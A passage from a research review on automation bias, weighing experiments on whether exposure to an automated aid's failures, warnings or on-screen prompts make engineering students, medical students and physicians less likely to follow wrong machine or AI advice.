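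The data on checking fit the account less well. Students who had never seen a failure showed no significant change over the session in the share of necessary readings they opened, though that share should have fallen if success erodes checking. In the experiment with 56 students, it also held steady, at about 93.5%. Those students did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues describe as an improvement in efficiency. A longer run of success didn't lead to more errors either. Students with no earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, although the numbers are too small for the drop to be meaningful.

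The experiment therefore supports the loop that starts with failure better than the one that starts with success. Checking may need more time to erode. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, and that a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. If erosion is that slow, checking that persists for two hours is weak evidence about a hospital, where a doctor may see correct advice for months between noticeable errors.

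The exposed students also kept checking at the same rate while their trust recovered. In the simplest version of the two loops, failure increases checking only by lowering trust, so checking should have fallen again as trust returned. Perhaps the students learned a rule from the failure, such as always opening the flow readings, and followed it regardless of how they felt about the aid. Such a rule would be valuable in clinical work because it wouldn't depend on clinicians staying suspicious of a system that is usually right. But nobody asked the students about rules, and two hours may also have been too short for checking to fall in response to the recovered trust.

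### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had opened them all and still followed the aid, even though the readings contradicted it.

To find out why, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had looked at and what those readings had shown. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much lower. They remembered what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

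What students recall is an imperfect measure of what they noticed. A student who has just confirmed a diagnosis may infer the nitrogen flow from it when asked, even if they briefly noticed the true reading. Students who spotted the error had more reason to remember the readings, which may partly explain why only 4 of those 77 failed to recall all of them.

The experiment with 56 students provides evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues measured how long students spent on each reading they opened. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had not differed in pace while the aid was still right, so their earlier pace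 did not predict who would miss the error.

This limits what exposure can achieve if it works only by making people look up more information. Of the nine students who made the error without having seen an earlier failure, at least three had already opened all the readings, so looking up more could not have helped them. If exposure had only made students open the remaining readings, we would expect three to five errors among the exposed students, but there were two. Exposure may therefore also have made students pay more attention to what they opened, but a difference of one to three students is far too small to establish this.

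A similar problem arose in the prescribing experiment, where many medical students followed a false alert after opening the drug entry that contradicted it. Some may have misunderstood the entry. This was less likely among the engineering students, whose training covered exactly the readings in their experiment. In either case, a hospital that counts how often staff open a reference after training could record an improvement without knowing whether they take in what they read.

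### Why reviews reach a gloomier conclusion

These results seem to contradict the literature reviews. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Lyell made the milder claim in 2017 that training had had little success. But Manzey co-wrote the first review, which came out in the same year as the experiment with 88 students, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

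Part of the contradiction comes from the word "prevent". Exposure reduced automation bias but did not strictly prevent it, since two of the 44 exposed students still followed the wrong diagnosis. The review's statement does not rule out a reduction. A hospital deciding whether to spend an hour on training would be more interested in the reduction.

The kind of training matters too. The students who had not seen the aid fail had practised for hours, could find the faults without help, had tried out the aid and had heard that they should always check it. Even so, 20% of them followed the wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 43% in the other. That agrees with the review's pessimism about practice and instructions, although the experiments can't show what the warning achieved because every group received it. Adding a failure to this training changed the result in the larger experiment.

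Manzey and colleagues appear to read the review the same way. Bahner and colleagues note that complacency and automation bias are persistent and hard to avoid, then propose experience of failures as a possible remedy. Manzey and colleagues cite the review in support when they suggest that training designers should take such experience into account. A reader who saw only the review's one-sentence verdict could easily conclude that the review dismisses the idea.

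The experiments give better reasons for caution than the review's wording. The evidence that exposure reduces commission errors rests mainly on 11 errors among 88 students using one simulator. The effect also depends on the type of failure shown in training. When Bahner and colleagues exposed students to missed alarms instead, 74% of all participants later followed a false diagnosis, and exposure made no difference to that rate. These results are enough to reject the claim that no form of training reduces automation bias, but they don't justify promising a hospital that its error rate will fall by three quarters.

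Applying these results to clinicians is also a bigger step than applying them to the industrial operators for whom the researchers designed the task. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble those operators, but they make no such claim about doctors or nurses. The inference is most plausible for clinical work that shares the simulator task's main features, where a clinician can check a recommendation within seconds against conclusive data and soon learns if it was wrong. Checking a drug alert against a reference is fairly similar, but a radiologist reading a mammogram has no such reference and may not learn of a missed cancer until years later.

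## Experiments on whether caution spreads to other functions, systems and tasks

A doctor who has learned to doubt an ECG program's reports of atrial fibrillation may be no better at spotting the rhythm disturbances it misses. Bahner and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with engineering students in the same spacecraft simulator and found no sign that caution carried over from the alarm function to the diagnostic function. By contrast, most studies of people who supervise several automated aids at once have found that one faulty aid lowers trust in the others too.

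### Missed faults in training

Twenty-four students took part, but the researchers excluded one who had ignored the instructions for detecting faults. On the first day the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second they trained with the automated aid for an hour and then took a 100-minute test.

During training, the exposed group faced ten faults. The aid raised no alarm for two of them and diagnosed the other eight correctly. The researchers asked these students to record each fault they noticed, and told them after every 20 minutes how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures. For the other group, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

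The test contained 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and the 13th, misdiagnosed the 14th, and dealt correctly with the rest.

| Behaviour in the test | Students who had met missed faults | Students who had only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on (first nine faults) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |

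At the first missed fault, exposure lowered the rate of omission errors by 62 percentage points, though with so few students the true reduction could be from about 20 to 80 points. The percentages match errors by 2 of 11 exposed and 8 of 10 unexposed students, so one or two unexposed students are missing from the count, and the paper doesn't explain why. The difference would still be statistically significant if two more unexposed students had caught the fault.

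By the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed because the unexposed students had improved. They apparently learned about as much from one missed fault during the test as the others had from two in training. They could learn without an instructor because a missed fault in this simulator eventually drives the oxygen or pressure out of its normal range. Training therefore spared the exposed students only the first error. That still matters if the first error harms a patient, and clinicians who never find out what their software missed would not catch up in this way.

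The paper describes the record-keeping and the feedback only for the exposed students, so practice may have made them better at spotting faults, as well as giving them more reason to look for them.

### Whether the caution reached the diagnoses

Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) followed the false diagnosis at the end of the test, and they came almost equally from both groups. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the unexposed students had by then met two missed faults during the test itself, while the exposed students had met four in total.

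The first nine faults are a cleaner test, because only the exposed group had seen the aid fail by then. Students opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Both groups could have checked more, since even students who hadn't seen an early failure opened 92% of the necessary readings in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues.

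However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given how much the students varied, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. It would also have missed a transferred effect as small as the increase of about five points in checking that Reichenbach and colleagues found after exposure to a false diagnosis. The increase in monitoring between alarms was only just statistically significant. Bahner and colleagues also did not test whether exposure affected monitoring more than it affected the checking of diagnoses, which a claim of a specific effect requires.

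Differences between individual students give some further support. Those who followed the false diagnosis had opened 49% of the necessary readings over the first nine faults, compared with 89% among those who caught it. But the two groups did not differ noticeably in how closely they monitored the system for missed faults between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena, but a sample of 23 students is too small to establish this.

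### The reverse experiment

In an earlier experiment by the same research group, from 2006, false diagnoses during training made participants check later diagnoses more thoroughly. According to Bahner and colleagues, however, those participants did not open more readings while no alarm was on, so they had not become more watchful for faults that the aid might fail to report.

The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. Students monitored more when they met missed faults and checked more when they met false diagnoses, but neither kind of failure had a detectable effect on the behaviour that would not have caught it. Because each measure detected a change in one experiment, the lack of a detectable change in the other is less likely to mean that the measure was too crude.

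Still, each experiment had only about 24 participants, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of monitoring in the 2006 data. Bahner and colleagues say the results of that analysis have no clear-cut interpretation. A stronger test would randomly assign more people to experience missed faults, false diagnoses, both or neither, and measure both behaviours in everyone.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should expose people to failures of every function they will later rely on. This is sensible even if the evidence against transfer is weak, because a trainer who relies on transfer needs evidence that it occurs. For doctors using ECG software, it would mean seeing both false reports of atrial fibrillation and rhythm disturbances that the software missed. Bahner and colleagues studied engineering students, so applying their conclusion to doctors is an inference, but a cautious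 one, since it doesn't assume that experiencing one kind of failure will make doctors wary of others.

### Studies in which distrust spread

Bahner and colleagues point out that the 2006 result conflicts with a 1996 process-control study, in which Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads between separate functions of a system. Most of the later evidence for spreading comes from tasks in which people watch several gauges, each with its own automated aid.

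Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants watch two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Participants had two automated aids, one more reliable than the other. They seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability and treat each aid accordingly. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record.

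When a system has only two gauges, a faulty aid makes up half of it, so it isn't very surprising that people lost trust in the whole system. Later experiments used more gauges. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) summarise one by Rice and Geels with four gauges and another by Geels-Blair and colleagues with eight, in which a single unreliable aid still lowered trust in the others. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, and the designs are so similar that this may be the same experiment as the one by Rice and Geels. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely reflected system-wide trust.

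Rice and colleagues then asked whether distrust would spread between largely unrelated devices. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, they surveyed 94 people in the United States online. Some imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the others imagined the same flight without the mistake. Those who imagined the failure reported less trust in the masks and in other equipment on the plane, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. In a second survey, of 120 people, they found the same pattern when a rental car's fuel warning light came on although the tank was almost full.

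These surveys are weak evidence about behaviour. Respondents read about a failure instead of experiencing one, and they never had to decide whether to use the autopilot. A low rating may reflect irritation with the airline as much as a judgement about its equipment. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail also lost more trust in the devices that were still working. The experiments with gauges deserve more weight because they recorded what participants did.

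### Alarms that sound and alarms that stay silent

The disagreement may come partly from differences in the kind of failure people experienced. Drawing on a 2004 paper by Meyer, Bahner and colleagues distinguish complying with alarms from relying on the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. Missed faults undermine this reliance, and consistent with that, the students exposed to failures in their experiment looked at more readings between alarms.

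Researchers disagree about whether one of these responses can change without the other. Bahner and colleagues cite Meyer and a 2007 paper by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley on this debate, but neither of the two experiments by Bahner's group resolves it, because neither included a false alarm. In the experiment with false diagnoses, the alarm correctly signalled a fault and only the explanation was wrong. Students could therefore learn to distrust the explanation without having any reason to doubt an alarm or the absence of one.

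False alarms may be the kind of failure most likely to spread distrust. Rice and colleagues report that in the experiment with eight gauges, false alarms from one aid lowered trust in the others more than misses did. This may be because a false alarm prompts people to check and notice the failure, while a miss can go undetected. If the same holds in hospitals, repeated pointless drug alerts might make a doctor distrust a whole prescribing program, while a failure to flag a dangerous drug might not affect the doctor's trust at all. The spacecraft simulator experiments did not test this, and the participants in the gauge experiments were not clinicians.

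In a process-control simulation, wrong advice from an automated aid lowered the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*). The aid had worked perfectly for several trials before it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate.

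None of these participants had seen the system fail beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of exposure. It does suggest that people most need exposure to wrong recommendations. If training shows them only problems that the system missed, and the resulting caution doesn't extend to its recommendations, they could still follow a wrong one, which may be the more harmful error.

But the ranking depends on how easily people can tell that advice is missing. The participants tested by Wickens and colleagues who got no advice still knew that they had a fault to diagnose, and could do it themselves. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a missed fault came with no alarm, so students who weren't looking for one didn't know anything was wrong. Among the unexposed students, the first such fault caused omission errors about as often as the false diagnosis caused commission errors.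 A radiologist whose AI fails to mark a cancer likewise gets no warning from the software.

### Conditions that could reconcile the findings

An experiment with a simulated smart home shows that the same failure can produce different patterns of trust. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), 82 university students were asked to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had a single assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The lights worked perfectly for 12 trials. Over the next 48 trials, the living-room light failed 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure.

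Both groups' trust in the living-room light fell from about 46 to about 22 on a 100-point scale. With four assistants, trust in the other three rooms hardly changed. With one assistant, it rose from about 46 to about 65. The researchers count this rise as system-wide trust, because one component's failure changed how people saw the others. But it is the opposite of spreading distrust, and may have happened because the working lights looked better next to a faulty one. The students as a whole used the assistant less often for the living room and more often for the other rooms, and the number of assistants had no significant effect on this.

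This shows that people can judge the parts of a system separately, at least when the task is easy, there is no time pressure, and they are told clearly which part has failed. A mistake in this task only left a kitchen dim, so the result is little evidence of how people would behave in safety-critical work, where mistakes do more harm.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that workload may explain why distrust spreads in other experiments, since people who are short of time or busy with a second task may be unable to treat each part separately. The explanation is reasonable but fits the evidence poorly. Students in the spacecraft simulator had two side tasks, yet their caution appeared to be specific, while distrust spread among Rice and Geels's participants even though they had only one task.

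Familiarity with the system fits the findings better. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies of trust in systems with several components ran over multiple days, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. In two of them, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others did not. Bahner and colleagues likewise gave their students hours of manual practice before introducing the aid. People who understand what each part does have less reason to blame the whole system when one part fails. But nobody has tested this explanation by varying the length of experience, and the smart-home students distinguished between components in under an hour.

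The similarity of the parts probably matters too. Aids on neighbouring gauges do the same job, so someone may reasonably suspect that they share the same defect. Detecting a fault and diagnosing it are different jobs, even when one device does both. A difference in appearance doesn't seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which one faulty drone lowered trust in three others, even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape.

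Another possible explanation is that the experiments required different actions from people who distrusted an aid. In the gauge experiments, participants could be cautious in the same way with every gauge, by disagreeing with the aid or looking for themselves. In the spacecraft simulator, students had to open readings while everything seemed normal to guard against a missed fault, and open particular readings after an alarm to guard against a false diagnosis. A student who distrusted the whole aid might still have changed only the routine in which training had shown a failure. Bahner and colleagues measured behaviour, not trust, so their results can't exclude this.

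If that explanation is right, clinicians' distrust might spread widely without making them much safer. A doctor who distrusts an ECG program after a false reading might question all of its readings, but would still need a separate habit of looking for rhythms it doesn't report. This hypothesis is based on studies of students and people monitoring gauges. It would be fairly easy to test with a set of ECGs in which the program misreads some rhythms and misses others.

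### Learning the system's error

People who don't recognise a system's errors may adopt them instead of becoming more cautious, and repeat them when the system is no longer there. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* with 86 medical students, mostly around 20 years old.

The students classified images of tissue for an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells in two colours, and the students had to classify it by the more common colour. For half of the students, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. After 12 practice cases, all of the students classified 60 images. A randomly chosen group of 43 received suggestions from a supposed AI, and the other 43 worked alone.

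The AI was right about 50 of the images and wrong about the other ten, which were all of one type. For students whose rule was that mostly dark samples were positive, it wrongly called samples with 40% dark cells positive. The researchers kept these errors out of the first ten cases so that early failures would not make students distrust the AI. Both groups then classified 25 more images without help. Students received no feedback on their answers in either phase.

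| Type of image | Group that had the AI | Group that worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Type the AI always got wrong, during the aided phase | 35% errors | 1% errors |
| The same type, after the AI was gone | 26% errors | 1% errors |
| Evenly balanced images, after the AI was gone | 76% of answers in line with the AI's error | 39% of answers in line with the AI's error |

The group that worked alone almost never made the mistake, so the students could do the task. About three-quarters of the error the AI had induced remained after the researchers removed the AI. The error also spread to evenly balanced images, a new kind of case with no correct answer under the rule. The AI group put most of them in the category the AI had wrongly favoured.

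These results make sense if some students had lowered their threshold for calling a sample positive. An AI that calls a sample positive at 40% dark cells appears to use a lower threshold than the official 50%, and anyone who adopts that threshold will also call a balanced sample positive. The averages don't show whether many students did this occasionally or a few did it consistently. The statistical tests treat each answer as independent, which overstates their certainty, but the gap between 26% and 1% is too large for that to matter much.

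Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Nobody had told them which suggestions were wrong, whereas students in the spacecraft simulator saw the alarm stay red after a mistaken repair. This difference may explain why failures made the simulator students more careful, while the students who used the AI became less accurate. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, and Vicente and colleagues didn't tell any group which suggestions were wrong, so their experiment can't show that feedback would have stopped the error from spreading.

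The task was much simpler than real diagnosis, and the students could know nothing about the disease beyond what the researchers told them. Trainees reading real scans have textbooks and supervisors to correct them, but they are also less certain of the right answer than students comparing two colours, which could make a consistent software error harder to detect. If the effect carries over to clinical training, a trainee whose software always overlooks one type of lesion could learn to overlook it too.

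Once the students worked alone, the AI group also made slightly fewer errors than the other group on the remaining types of image, although both groups made very few (under 1% against 2%). The students seem to have learned from the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. They carried the AI's way of classifying into their unaided work, rather than a more careful way of looking.

### Clinicians and later work

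No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians who recognise one kind of error become better at catching other kinds, or errors by a different system. The closest is the experiment by Vicente and colleagues, in which medical students carried over a mistake rather than caution.

The direct evidence on transfer therefore comes from engineering students and concerns two functions of one device. Applying it to a doctor who moves from ECG software to a prescribing program means assuming that it holds for different people, a different task and a different system. The studies of gauges suggest that some distrust might carry over, but their participants used the aids side by side, rather than encountering a second one months later on another ward.

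The evidence is also limited in time, because Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same day. The exposed students kept up their extra monitoring over the first nine faults without a significant decline, and they were no worse at the second missed fault than at the first. The effect on checking diagnoses lasted about as long in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. As in that experiment, the students' vigilance may have been more a response to that day's aid than a lasting habit.

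In one process-control experiment, researchers trained 45 participants on a simulation and tested them after a longer delay of a week. During training, the automation worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. Participants who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault in the test. This fits with the finding that experiencing missed faults doesn't protect people against misdiagnoses. The differences in trust produced by training disappeared during the test.

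Careful checking may persist even though the differences in trust disappeared, since the students tested by Reichenbach and colleagues kept checking while their trust recovered. But caution is easier to maintain during a week away from a simulator than during a week of mostly correct outputs on a ward, and nobody has measured how much remains after such a week on a ward.

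## Trials of lessons, warnings and prompts

Most clinical attempts to reduce automation bias rely on instruction, given in a course beforehand, in a warning at the start of the task, or in a message next to the recommendation. A direct test of exposure would randomly assign clinicians or clinical students to practise with either a faulty system or a sound one, then compare the two groups on new cases. No such trial has turned up.

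The nearest thing to it is a teaching exercise piloted with 185 second-year medical students and reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. But a student who knew the chatbot had misled her would also call it influential, so the ratings don't show whether students could tell the difference.

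The 26 students whose answers got worse would be the interesting ones to follow up, especially if a teacher had shown them what went wrong. Hayden and colleagues recommend a faculty-led debriefing, but they report no second case, which might have shown whether these students had become more careful, and no comparison group that skipped the exercise.

### Physicians who had taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan with much more training. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what these models can do, how to phrase requests to them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

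The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. A randomly chosen half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning.

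| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

Both kinds of difference understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because they average over all six cases, and both groups had correct advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the raw reasoning score by about 23 points in the cases they affected, and the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger. But the comparison group had good advice instead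 of none, so part of the gap comes from the other group missing out on that help, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Qazi and colleagues randomised the errors but not the training, which was a condition of entry, as FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* confirms. The trial therefore shows that automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training reduced it. Testing that would require assigning physicians at random to take the course or not, then giving everyone the same mixture of correct and wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 physicians, also cannot show the effect of training, because all its participants had been trained.

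The course may also have exposed physicians to ChatGPT's mistakes. The entry rules required hands-on practice, and anyone who practises with ChatGPT for hours will probably notice some. But there is no record of how many each physician noticed, so the trial isn't evidence that exposure fails.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that the result resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, for example, can also mislead a physician. If physicians would have done just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's note, the trial shows that wrong information is harmful but provides little evidence about automation.

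The trial can't answer this, because the planted errors reached physicians only as advice from ChatGPT. A better comparison would give physicians the same wrong suggestions, labelled as the software's for one group and as a colleague's for another. If physicians were more willing to follow the suggestions labelled as the software's, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense. Another group would need to work without suggestions, since Cusacovich and colleagues found that physicians sometimes reach the software's wrong answer on their own.

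The label matters for training, though not to a patient who gets the wrong treatment. If physicians are about equally easy to mislead whatever the source of the advice, an exercise that lowers their trust in one program addresses only a small part of the problem, and a general habit of checking advice would help more.

### Prompts shown with the advice

The same group then tested whether a prompt could help physicians judge the advice as they read it. In a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. This time all the physicians could consult the same advice, and a randomly chosen half also saw the prompt.

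ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the prompt's two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, a traffic light showed the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the particular recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

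Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, though its size is uncertain. This trial and the first differed in their physicians, ChatGPT version and comparison groups, so comparing this gain with the first trial's loss of 12 to 14 points does not reliably show how much of that loss the prompt would undo.

The abstract gives only this overall figure, with no separate results for wrong and correct advice. If the prompt made no difference when the advice was correct, the gain when it was wrong was about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on correct advice would produce almost the same average, and a hospital would want to know about that loss. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the prompt's effect across the signals, which should help to separate the two results.

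There is also no evidence that the effect outlasted the prompt. The registration describes a single session of about 75 minutes and lists no later test without the prompt. There is some reason to doubt that the benefit would last, because the traffic light helped physicians spot bad advice. A physician who rechecks advice when the light turns red hasn't necessarily become better at spotting bad advice unaided, and may look less carefully when the light is green.

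The light may also have been unusually accurate in this trial. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and one of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1, which evidently also produced the original recommendations. A model could plausibly detect a mistake that someone else inserted into its answer more readily than one it made itself. With ChatGPT's own errors, the raters might make the same mistake, and the light would then show green.

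A simpler prompt, with no information about the case, did not help physicians in Japan. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, had 20 physicians read 20 cases, each with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. For each case, ten of the physicians had to answer yes or no to whether the right diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, and the ten who weren't asked diagnosed 46% correctly. The data are compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 4-point gain, so a large benefit is unlikely.

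The yes-or-no answers suggest why. When the right diagnosis was on the list, the physicians said so 87% of the time, but when it was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. Asking them whether the AI was wrong gave them no way to find out, and they had only three minutes per case. Qazi and colleagues tested a prompt that at least indicated which recommendations deserved a second look. That could explain why the results differed, but so could chance, because the Japanese study was small.

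Another common proposal is to have the software cite its sources so that physicians can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians was 70.8% unaided and 82.6% with help from a language model. When physicians disagreed with the model and it was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they disagreed and it was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

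The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused all of this. A physician already convinced by the answer could have read the source more generously. Still, the result is a reason for caution about checking advice only against sources the software has picked, because those sources were selected to agree with it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment, by contrast, could check an alert against an independent drug reference.

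### Misleading explanations

Explanations can do similar harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

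According to the news service EndoAI (2026), 70% of the misled students' wrong answers were the specific one that the explanation argued for, compared with 25% in the group without explanations and 30% in the group with correct ones. The effect was much larger on the most persuasive items, where 82% of the misled students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those without an explanation. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

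The group without explanations shows how tempting each wrong answer was by itself, a baseline that the first trial by Qazi and colleagues lacked. But nobody received the same misleading explanation from a human teacher, so the objection by Zwaan and colleagues applies here too. Each explanation was either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect, because real AI output tends to mix the two.

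In judging whether exposure to errors helps, the students' confidence may matter more than their accuracy. Among the misled students, confidence was not a reliable guide to whether an answer was right. Goddard suggested that experience of errors might prompt clinicians to verify when they are unsure, but people who have just read a convincing explanation may not feel unsure. They would also be unlikely to discover the error themselves, so a training exercise built on such cases would have to point it out afterwards.

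Some explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. In the radiology experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that AuntMinnieEurope describes, heatmaps cut the rate at which junior radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. The heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, so a radiologist could look at the highlighted area and see that nothing was there. A junior student reading a false statement about a disease in a fluent paragraph has nothing comparable to inspect.

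*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary, compares the results of Teng and colleagues with more encouraging findings from Xin and colleagues. In the study by Xin and colleagues, people who engaged more with AI assistance later had higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ordinary experience with AI may teach people to judge it, but people who choose to use AI a lot may also differ from others to begin with, and a high literacy score doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong advice, as the physicians in Pakistan showed.

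### Warnings before the task

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) isolated the effect of simply telling people beforehand that a system makes mistakes, which the studies above cannot do. They ran three experiments in which they warned some participants and not others. The first had 175 university students (average age 18.5), and the other two had 198 and 243 adults recruited online. None of the samples consisted of clinicians.

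Participants did the same task that Vicente, Matute and colleagues had given to medical students. They classified tissue images by colour, first with a supposed AI that was always wrong about one type (ten of the 60 images), then alone. In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The other two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

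The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Participants | Information given | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 198 adults | General warning | 17% | 14% |
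| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 243 adults | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages from the first experiment fit that conclusion, but the difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion. On the last five wrong recommendations, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students who had read nothing. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

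The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third while the AI was on, although the wording was identical. Across the two experiments combined, the reduction was roughly 8 percentage points, from 32% to 24%. This rough average is probably a better guide than either result alone. Even the warned participants in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as people who had never had the AI.

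After the AI was removed, warned participants in the third experiment made fewer errors than unwarned ones (15% against 24%). Vicente and Matute see this as protection against absorbing the AI's mistake, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had worked alone throughout. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which is the direct test of the warning, was not significant. The second experiment is better evidence, since warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones.

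The warnings don't seem to have made people reject correct advice. In the first experiment, the three groups did about equally well on the images that the AI classified correctly. This is only partly reassuring, because people make very few errors on this task without help and could ignore all of the AI's advice with almost no loss of accuracy. A doctor who ignored a good diagnostic program might be much less accurate as a result.

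### What happened to people who met errors without a warning

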